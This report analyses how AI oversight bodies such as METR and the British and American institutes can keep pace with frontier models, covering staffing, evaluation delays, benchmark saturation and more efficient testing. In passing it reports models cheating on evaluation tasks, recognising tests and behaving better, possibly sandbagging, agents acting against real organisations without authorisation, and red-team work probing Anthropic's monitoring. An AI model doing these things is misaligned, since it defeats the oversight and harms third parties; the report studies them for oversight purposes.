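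Oversight bodies also need people who know particular subjects, and they fill some of the gaps by borrowing specialists. The AI Office has a panel of 60 independent scientists, and IFP expects other federal agencies to help the American centre build tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. Borrowing can supply rare knowledge quickly, but outside experts have other work and may not be free when a developer releases a model. Christoph considers independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. Oversight bodies that recruit from one another do not increase the total number of qualified people.

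The American centre is small, but Transformer reports that it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The British institute's larger staff and budget may have helped. The comparison is weak evidence of skill, though, because the companies choose which findings to include.

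### Must auditors match the developer's team?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs expertise matching the development team role for role. He told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors cannot audit a job none of them understands. By this standard, adding people to an oversight body does little good unless they fill the missing roles.

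The argument is strongest for audits of how a company works. Suppose a developer claims that it removed dangerous biological material from its training data. An auditor who has never prepared such data may read the company's records and find nothing wrong, because they don't know which records should exist or where the filtering usually fails. More documents won't solve this. Chiodo says that auditors with a million documents get as little done as auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to people. But interviews also work badly when the auditor doesn't know what to ask.

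The requirement is too strict for most evaluations. METR's staff examined what GPT-5.6 Sol did during its tasks and caught it cheating. They had to understand software and the ways models cheat, but they did not need a counterpart for every engineer who trained it. Narrow audits also need fewer roles. An auditor checking who can copy a model's weights needs security specialists but not an expert in training data.

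Staffing an oversight body with the same roles as the developer may also not be enough. A company might employ nobody who understands how a terrorist group would make a weapon, and an audit team with the same roles would lack that knowledge too. Government bodies can sometimes get it from other parts of government.

An oversight body can match every role at a developer without matching the developer's size. Suppose that twenty kinds of job at a frontier company affect safety. One specialist in each could examine several companies in turn, so a team of twenty might be enough for a slow cycle of audits. The AI Office's safety team could in principle put almost two people on each role. AVERI's planned staff of 14 could not cover all twenty roles, even if all 14 were auditors. In a team with only one specialist per role, one resignation would leave part of every company unexamined until a replacement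 was ready.

Chiodo's rule is therefore a reasonable standard for auditors who vouch for a company's safety practices as a whole. Auditors who lack some of the necessary expertise can still do useful work if they tell readers which parts of the company they were not competent to judge.

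## How many models are examined, and in how much time

An oversight body's throughput is the number of models or companies it can examine in a given period. Its coverage is the share of the relevant models or companies that it examines. Throughput depends mostly on the body itself, while coverage also depends on how often developers release models and which releases count. For example, GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, and METR evaluated only the flagship, Sol. METR covered the whole release if the family counts as one model, or a third of it if each model counts separately. The other two models are hard to dismiss as minor, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company treats all three as highly capable in hacking and in biology and chemistry.

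### Why a day of runs takes at least a week

METR's time-horizon evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which in theory should take about a day. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, so the runs account for at most about 14 percent of that time.

METR's staff spend most of the remaining time setting up the model, restarting failed runs and reviewing the results for cheating. Open-weight models need extra preparation because staff must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, since METR's tasks are private, keeps no data. After the runs, staff check whether the model had a large enough text allowance, since a model that ran out would look weaker than it is.

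Running the tasks twice as fast would therefore save about half a day. METR is trying to speed up the process, but the larger savings would have to come from the work people do before and after the runs. Review may take longer as models cheat more.

### From release to published result

METR keeps a dated log of the results it adds to its public chart. The table shows every closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that METR added between November 2025 and April 2026, and the number of days from the model's public release to its entry in the log.

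| Model | Public release | Result published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
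| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |

The median wait is about a month, which is longer than the evaluation needs. METR's log doesn't record when work on each model began, so a long wait could mean that the model waited for staff or that it needed repeated runs. METR also moved to a larger set of tasks that winter, which may explain part of the delay for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 but not the 55 days for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

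METR's Gemini 3 Pro result was soon out of date for readers who wanted to know about the newest models. Two days after METR published it, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro two weeks later.

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in partnership with OpenAI and published its report the day the model was released. It published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol 13 days before the date on OpenAI's system card. The wait between a model's release and the evaluator's report therefore depends on when the developer lets the evaluator start and how fast the evaluator works.

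Early access can also mean that a finding is older when the public sees it. METR recorded its observations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, but METR's summary of that evaluation (2026) came out 47 days later, on 9 November. By then METR had published a broader assessment of Anthropic based on much more internal information.

In May 2026 METR named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent models without a time horizon. It had added ten models since mid-November, including an open-weight model and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its coverage over those months was therefore at most 10 of 13 models, or 77 percent, and probably lower, because the three it named were only examples. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

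Another body may examine a model that METR misses. Britain's AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills and reports that the model was one of the strongest it had tried. But a hacking test can't replace METR's measurement, and a model may have plenty of results for one danger and none for another.

### Many shallow examinations and a few deep ones

Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI models resist misuse, has the largest public count of models examined. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* holds 78 model reports, five of them dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. The company's researchers write a set of benchmarks once and reuse it to test new releases. Recent reports each contain 8 to 16 results. Gray Swan does not run every test on every model. It lists 54 models for its test of safeguards against chemical misuse and only 20 for its test of how often agents cheat, about a quarter of the number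 of reports.

The government bodies publish much less. NIST lists four assessments of newly released models by the American centre between April and August 2026, including one joint assessment with the British institute. All four concern Chinese models. This count is a poor measure of how many models the centre examines, because the centre also tests American models under voluntary agreements and may share those results only with the companies or other parts of government.

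The British institute's public record is also incomplete, and an estimate of its coverage based on its blog would be too low. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of testing models before and after release, across subjects from biology to human influence. In the first ten months of 2026, four posts on AISI's blog presented tests of a single named model. Others compared several models at once, in one case seven on simulated computer networks. The institute also found weaknesses in GPT-5.6, which has no post of its own.

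At the other extreme, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 and published its Frontier Risk Report in May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and private information about how the companies use and monitor their agents. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts that a METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, trying to get past its monitoring as a malicious model might. METR did a second round of risk assessment between August and October.

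Most of METR's recent pre-release work has been much lighter. In its June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. METR did not find one, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

In 2026, METR evaluated two further Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. It had access to each for ten business days and published summaries of both evaluations in September. The Mythos 5.1 evaluation relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, but METR also ran a few tests of its own. The Opus 5.5 evaluation used five tasks.

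Readers may give a shallow examination more weight than its evaluators intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that external testing produced findings consistent with the company's own judgement of the model's research abilities. METR had described its evaluation as preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Both statements can be true, but a reader who learns only that outsiders tested the model may assume the testing was more thorough than it was.

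The sum of these counts would therefore mean little. Any oversight body can examine more models in the same time by doing less with each one, so a claim about coverage needs to include what the body did with each model it counted.

### Days instead of weeks

*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports that some testers had far less time than before to study a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it. They soon reach the limit and can't finish a large evaluation before the release. Axios doesn't say how many testers had these problems.

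When evaluation teams share access to a model, they may not have time to finish their runs. As a rough example, suppose an evaluation needs a thousand runs, each using five million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. That is five billion tokens in total. If the developer allows a billion tokens a day and four teams share them equally, each team needs 20 days. A team with two weeks of access could complete at most 70 percent of its runs, and reviewing the results faster would not make up for the missing 30 percent.

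Material for harder tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

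A test with 40 of these flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on it. That is 20 to 40 percent of the maximum Congress appropriated for the American centre in fiscal year 2026. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead, but the evaluator would then have no known answers to mark the model against, and the model might attack systems whose owners had not agreed to a test.

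During a routine hacking evaluation at AISI, the British institute, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. In October 2026 AISI described the security changes it had made since. Such precautions are necessary, but they can make tests take longer to prepare.

### An upper limit on coverage

Suppose developers release λ relevant models a month and an oversight body can examine μ of them. Over T months, developers release λT models and the body completes at most μT examinations. Ignoring any work in hand at the start, its coverage is:

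coverage ≤ μT / λT = μ/λ

Coverage can't exceed 100 percent, and better scheduling can't change that. The body can raise coverage only by examining more models, making each examination shallower or counting fewer models as relevant.

Anthropic's recent releases give a rough idea of λ. Judging by METR's summaries and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, or one every 38 days on average. Five companies releasing models at that rate would produce about four a month.

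A team that did one time-horizon evaluation at a time, at two weeks each, would complete about 2.2 a month and could cover at most roughly 54 percent of models. If it tried to examine every model in order, its backlog would grow by almost two models a month. After a year, about 22 models would be waiting, and the newest would wait ten months.

At one week per examination, the team could complete 4.3 a month, which might be just enough if developers spaced their releases evenly, but they don't. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Suppose that releases come at random, examinations vary randomly in length, and the team handles one model at a time. By a standard result from queueing theory, the average time from release to finished examination is then 1/(μ − λ) months, where μ is the number of examinations the team can complete a month and λ is the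 number of models released a month. A team that can complete five a month when developers release four will take a month on average, even though each examination lasts only about six days. An oversight body that wants prompt results therefore needs spare capacity, even though it will look wasteful in months with few releases.

Access sets a separate limit. Let a be the share of models whose developers allow outside testing before release. Then:

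pre-release coverage ≤ the smaller of a and μ/λ

Suppose developers let an oversight body examine 40 percent of models before release, and the body has the capacity to examine 54 percent. If it learns to work twice as fast, it could eventually examine every model after release, but it could still examine at most 40 percent before release.

### People, computing power, time or permission

Staff capacity seems to be the main constraint on testing models that are already on sale. METR needed no special permission to test Gemini 3.1 Pro after its release, and the runs should have taken about a day, but the result appeared after 55 days. METR attributes its gaps and omissions to limited capacity. The delay may also partly reflect priorities, since METR says it tends to favour evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI, and its staff have other projects.

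Computing power matters more for evaluators who give models long tasks and let them use many tokens. METR discloses that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it tokens as well as access, which partly protects it from this cost. Its supply of computing power therefore depends partly on the companies' goodwill. A government body with its own budget is less dependent, but it still can't buy extra use of an unreleased model if the developer refuses to sell it.

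Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks most of the problems with outside testing arise because evaluators need companies' permission. Chan told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them, and that short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all seem to result from this. Chan is probably right about the first two, since a developer could start outside testing earlier or raise the usage limit. The argument is weaker for benchmarks, because an evaluator with a legal right to test every model would still have to pay the market price for an unpublished software flaw, and METR would still have needed harder tasks to find the upper limit of Mythos 5.

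Permission also affects what evaluators can publish. METR had far more inside information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than for its ten-day evaluations. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it might help other developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, but outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions. To do so, a second team would have to negotiate its own access and repeat much of the work.

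Before a release, permission usually limits evaluators more than staffing does, since it determines whether they can start, how long they have and how much they can use the model. Hiring more evaluators would help little until developers or the law gave them more time and access. If a law guaranteed early access, the number of people needed might be manageable. Suppose a moderately thorough examination took four people three weeks. Four releases a month would then require 48 person-weeks, or about 11 people working full time. The EU AI Office's safety team is more than three times that size, but its members have other duties, and they could not examine a model properly without tests hard enough for it.

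## How quickly evaluation methods wear out

A test's service life is the time from its first use until it stops giving useful results on the newest models. The end date is rarely clear, because people use tests for different purposes. A test that no longer shows an upper limit to the best model's ability may still be useful for ranking weaker models or tracking a long-term trend. But oversight bodies often need that upper limit to conclude that a model can't yet do something dangerous.

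### Saturation, contamination and cheating

A test saturates when models score so high that it no longer shows an upper limit to their ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened to MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020. The best model scored 43.9 percent that year, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88 and 93 percent. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93 percent without cheating.

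Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation from published scores. They take the gap between the best model and the fifth best and divide it by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. If the result is R, their saturation index is:

S = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the leading models become impossible to tell apart. On a 500-question test where the top model scores 90 percent, the index is about 0.96 if the fifth-best model scores 88 percent and about 0.16 if it scores 75 percent. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of 60 widely used language tests were saturated, and that older tests were saturated more often.

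This index doesn't measure everything an oversight body needs from a test. If the best model scored 99 percent and the fifth-best scored 75 percent, the index would be close to zero because the test still separates the models. But the test would provide almost no information about how much harder a task the best model could manage.

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers have entered a model's training data, so a good score partly reflects memory. Evaluators can keep the questions private, but a test can still become saturated as models improve enough to answer its questions without having seen them. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were little better protected against saturation than public ones, though this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 tests were private. Tests that experts put together lasted longer.

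A model can also cheat, or recognise the test and change its behaviour. This can ruin even a test that is still hard and secret, because a loophole that no model found in 2024 may be easy for a model to find in 2026. In its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR wrote that AI systems typically recognise tests and behave better as a result. Capable models might also deliberately score lower. METR was considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but did not know whether they would be feasible.

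Evaluators need to know why a test has stopped working before they replace it. Harder tasks address saturation and unpublished tasks address contamination, but a model can cheat on both kinds of task.

### The history of METR's time-horizon suite

METR published the first version of its time-horizon suite in March 2025. The tasks that determined the results mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. By November, frontier models could complete many of them, and METR (2025) reported that it was building longer ones.

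The enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, came out on 29 January 2026 and changed the apparent speed of progress as well as the range of the test. According to METR (2026), time horizons since 2024 had doubled every 109 days on the old tasks and every 89 days on the new set. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Replacing a worn-out test can therefore make it harder to compare new results with old ones.

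The enlarged suite was close to saturation within weeks. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR's method relies on failures at long tasks to show where a model's ability runs out, and Opus 4.6 failed too few. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's progress report for that winter described the suite as "now nearly saturated".

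On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. An accompanying notice said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or longer.

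Cheating made matters worse in June, when METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR gave a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours when it counted those runs as failures, and 13 to 11,400 hours when it discarded them. The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. With more long tasks in the suite, METR could have lost some to cheating and still had enough data.

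METR also believes that its instructions to a model can affect how often the model cheats, so better wording might keep a test useful a little longer. But METR warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

The first suite lasted about ten months before METR enlarged it, and the enlarged one lasted 99 days before METR put the notice on its chart. METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026, more than six months after the notice, and had published evaluations of five new models in between. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence about models' ability to speed up AI research, and its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon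 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks.

### What METR used in the meantime

In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR focused on two questions rather than a time horizon: whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. One of the five tasks, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests a model's reasoning about concepts using arguments that people have rated.

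A speed contest has no maximum score, so it should saturate more gradually than a list of problems, although improvements will become harder to find. But one contest covers a much narrower range of work than a suite of more than two hundred tasks.

METR made up for this partly with information from the developer. It judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and based this judgement mainly on the speedrun, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. A questionnaire can't saturate, but its value depends on the company's knowledge and candour. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

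Even extensive access to a company doesn't guarantee a clear measurement. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic had said in September that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. According to Newsroom America, METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there.

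Experiments with people can wear out too. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked with and without AI, and found that early-2025 models slowed them down. When it repeated the trial with newer models, some programmers refused to take part or left out work they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on each task was no longer a useful measure. METR concluded that the newer models did speed programmers up, probably by more than the raw data suggested, but that the method had become unreliable.

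### Tests of programming and hacking

METR also funded MirrorCode and developed it with the research group Epoch AI, partly to measure performance on longer tasks. A model must rebuild a complete program without seeing the original source code. Its version must match the original's output exactly, including on tests the model never sees. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and biology software.

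Models had solved part of the MirrorCode benchmark before its developers finished it. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full version followed in June (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent, although every model still failed the most complex tasks. The benchmark could therefore still show the limits of what models can do, but much of it was already too easy to measure further progress by the leading models.

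It is hard to estimate how long an evaluation task would take a person. Clark (2026) describes one task that Opus 4.7 completed in 14 hours for $251, and that Epoch AI and METR believe would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The longer estimate is 8.5 times the shorter, or about three doublings. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, that gap equals roughly a year of progress.

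Evaluations also take longer to run as tasks get longer. On one of the largest MirrorCode tasks, a model worked without stopping for 19 days, and the run cost $2,600. Anthropic gave METR only ten business days with Opus 5.5, so METR could not have finished such a run.

SWE-bench Verified failed for different reasons. OpenAI released this test of 500 real software problems in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name that the problem had never mentioned.

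Those 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the test. If models can't solve any of them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent. Three experts had reviewed every problem before the test came out, but that had not been enough.

Some models already knew parts of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes. When OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test, all three could reproduce parts of the problems or the original solutions. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found less contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed".

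Tests of hacking ability have become outdated at least as fast. According to *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents beat every public hacking test within four weeks. By late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so Slater has a reason to advertise its agents, but Constantin also quotes the 2026 AI Index, which says that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". Many of the older tests were scripted puzzles or searches for known bugs, which recent reasoning models solve easily.

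| Test | First use | Stopped being useful | Service life | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | About 2024 | About 4 years | Saturation |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months | Contamination and faulty scoring |
| METR's first suite | March 2025 | January 2026, when METR enlarged it | 10 months | Too few long tasks |
| METR's enlarged suite | January 2026 | May 2026, for time horizons above 16 hours | Just over 3 months | Saturation |

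The table suggests that service lives are getting shorter, but four well-known tests are not a fair sample, and the end dates are partly a matter of judgement. METR's enlarged suite kept many of its older tasks, so part of it had worn out before release.

### Building tests ahead of the models

In 2024, Apollo Research named the resulting shortage the "evals gap", meaning that safety claims may require more and better evaluations than anyone has built. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for a separate problem, in which test results fail to predict how a model behaves in use.

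Some arithmetic shows how much work it takes to avoid a shortage. Suppose a test takes B months to build and lasts L months. To measure without interruption, evaluators must finish a new test every L months. Each one spends B months under construction, so the average number of projects under way is:

projects under way = B/L

If a test takes 12 months to build and lasts 18, as SWE-bench Verified did, replacing it on time takes two-thirds of one team's time, so a single team could do it with six months free between projects. If the test lasts only as long as METR's enlarged suite, the work would take about 3.7 teams, so an oversight body would need four working at once on the same kind of test. It would need more teams for hacking, biology and every other danger it covers.

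Twelve months is an assumption, but METR's dates make it plausible. METR was already building longer tasks in November 2025 and published its big update a year later, although some of the early work probably went into the January suite.

The designers also have to write tests for models that don't exist yet. If a test takes B months to build and capability doubles every D months, capability doubles B/D times before the test is ready. With a build time of 12 months and a doubling every four months, that is three doublings. If the best models can complete 16-hour tasks when the team starts, the team must expect them to complete 128-hour tasks by the time the test is ready. For the test to last another four months, it needs tasks of about 256 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

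A small forecasting error can leave a test with no useful life. If capability doubles every three months instead of four, models gain four doublings during the year of construction, and the test is worn out on the day it is released. If the designers aim too high, every model fails and the test can't distinguish between them. Including tasks of many lengths protects against forecasting errors, but the designers then have to build more tasks. If the team halves the build time to six months, it needs half as many projects at once and, at the four-month doubling rate, has to aim only 1.5 doublings ahead.

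METR's method gets more expensive as tasks get longer, because METR has to time people doing them. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of fifty such tasks would cost at least $800,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs for weeks.

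More money can't remove the delay. After another year of four-month doublings, the equivalent task would take a person 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks. In those seven months, the length of task that models can complete would have almost doubled twice. Hiring more people would not help, because METR uses tasks that don't split easily into independent pieces. Evaluators can ask experts to estimate the time instead, but the estimates can be as wide as MirrorCode's range of 2 to 17 weeks.

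IFP's budget for the American centre is based on long-lasting tests, so it would also be too low if tests wore out quickly. Replacing a test every 18 months instead of every six years would cost four times as much per year, even if each new test cost the same as the last.

### What a worn-out test is still good for

A saturated test still sets a lower limit on a model's ability, which is enough for some rules. If a rule requires stronger safeguards once a model can do a certain thing, evaluators need only one sound test showing that it can. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation isn't always bad, since it may mean that models have mastered the task.

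Decisions about dangerous abilities usually also need an upper limit on what a model can do. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with making known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. A lower limit can support the judgement about known weapons. To support the judgement about new ones, Anthropic needed evidence that the model still failed at something important, and it cited several weaknesses that it had also found in Mythos 5.1. An oversight body no longer has that kind of evidence once a model passes every available test.

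The defence works only for saturation. A model that has memorised the answers or exploited a fault in the scoring may not have the tested ability at all, so its score doesn't set even a lower limit. GPT-5.2 succeeded on problems that were almost impossible to solve fairly, so its success is weak evidence of how well it programs.

Worn-out tests can also still show a trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Individual models' time horizons were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis also could not rule out a bias that would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people.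 An overseer might therefore know roughly how fast models are improving without knowing whether a particular model is ahead of the trend.

People who build a test also keep what they learned from it. MirrorCode's developers knew how models cheat and designed the test to prevent it. Epoch AI explains that the developers score each solution in a separate environment without the original program, so a model can't pass the work to that program. Hidden tests catch solutions that only store the expected answers. Such experience should shorten the build time and lengthen the service life of later tests, and so reduce the number of projects an oversight body needs.

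But experience with programming tests is less useful for work that software can't mark. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, so its staff had to decide what a good answer looked like. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* argues that saturation is less alarming than it seems, partly because AI can help build new tests faster. METR tried something similar by asking models to design new evaluations, but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, so for now people still have to decide what is worth testing.

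## Whether overseers can learn faster

In the simple model of the lag, the gap between an oversight body and the newest models settles at g/k, where g is the speed of AI progress and k is the body's learning rate. Doubling k would halve the gap, but the gap would return to its old size if g then doubled too. For a lasting gain, the body needs methods that improve as models do.

Researchers and evaluators have proposed asking models fewer questions, giving more of the work to AI, creating a market of private auditors, and sharing tools and results between institutes.

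### Asking fewer questions

Most tests include many questions that are far too easy or far too hard for a given model, so the answers reveal little about its ability. Evaluators can use item response theory, a method from human testing, to identify the more informative questions.

It places models and questions on a single scale. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b. The model's chance of answering correctly is:

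P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a model's ability, θ, equals a question's difficulty, b, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance changes around that point. Researchers give the questions to many models and find the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the answers.

A question tells an evaluator most about a model when the answer is hard to predict. The information it provides is:

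I = a²P(1 − P)

If a is 2, a question at the model's own level provides 1 unit of information. A question two points easier, which the model has a 98 percent chance of answering correctly, provides only 0.07. Ten well-matched questions therefore measure the model's ability about as precisely as 140 of the easy ones.

An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, asks the question that provides the most information at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that the test ends when the standard error of the estimate, which is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, falls below a chosen limit.

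*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions and up to 192 models. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, wrongly refuse harmless ones, and answer truthfully. The researchers calibrated the questions on three-quarters of the models and tried the shortened tests on the rest. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions put the models in nearly the same order as the full test and reduced the testing needed by 97 to 99 percent. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) covered six safety benchmarks and found reductions of 80 to 99.9 percent wherever a shortened test could reproduce the full test's ranking well enough.

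These figures overstate the importance of how the questions are chosen, since ten random questions would save just as much. On the three benchmarks, adaptive selection reduced the error in the estimated score by 18 to 34 percent compared with ten random questions. With 50 questions, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

The fitted scale can also expose suspicious patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models to behave with maximum caution during a test, either throughout or only in certain cases. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary models, the pattern of answers revealed 80 to 100 percent of the selectively cautious models. It missed most models that were cautious throughout, but comparing each model with its earlier ability caught 84 percent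 of those. These models were following a simple instruction, and a model trained to avoid detection might be much harder to catch.

An overseer can also easily repeat a short test after release. When one online model was given the same truthfulness test two months apart, its results differed on about a third of the questions, compared with the 2 percent expected from ordinary variation. Overseers could use such checks to detect that a company has changed a model since the last examination.

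But item response theory can't supply harder questions, because it helps evaluators choose among questions that people have already written and tried on many models. If a new model passes them all, each answer adds almost no information and the estimate of its ability has no clear upper limit. If every model fails a task, the results show that the task is hard but not how hard, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed any question on which all the models got the same result. In a test of dangerous abilities, though, evaluators will next need the tasks that no model can do yet.

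Calibration is also least reliable at the frontier, where there are few models to learn from. The study's 192 models include small versions of GPT-5 but not the full model, and no Claude Opus after Opus 4. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions, in which the fitting methods fast enough for large benchmarks could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread.

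*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) offers a partial remedy. When a model is beyond the range of the existing questions, software combines simple requests with techniques that make them harder, until it finds versions that the model passes about half the time. This may work well for testing refusals, since there are many ways to disguise a harmful request. It is much less promising for a programming task that takes a person six weeks, because someone still has to design the task and time a person doing it.

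Evaluators can also reduce the number of runs without a calibrated set of questions. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, free software that keeps every task in the test but stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough or has settled. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

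Both methods shorten the time needed to examine one model, but in an evaluation like METR's the runs are only a small part of that time. The saving matters more when evaluators have limited access to an unreleased model. In the earlier example, four teams sharing a connection each needed 20 days for their runs. With 57 percent fewer runs, each team would need less than nine days and could finish within a two-week window. METR might save less, since it attempts each task only six times.

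The saving could grow in money terms as runs get longer and more expensive. It still ends with the test's service life.

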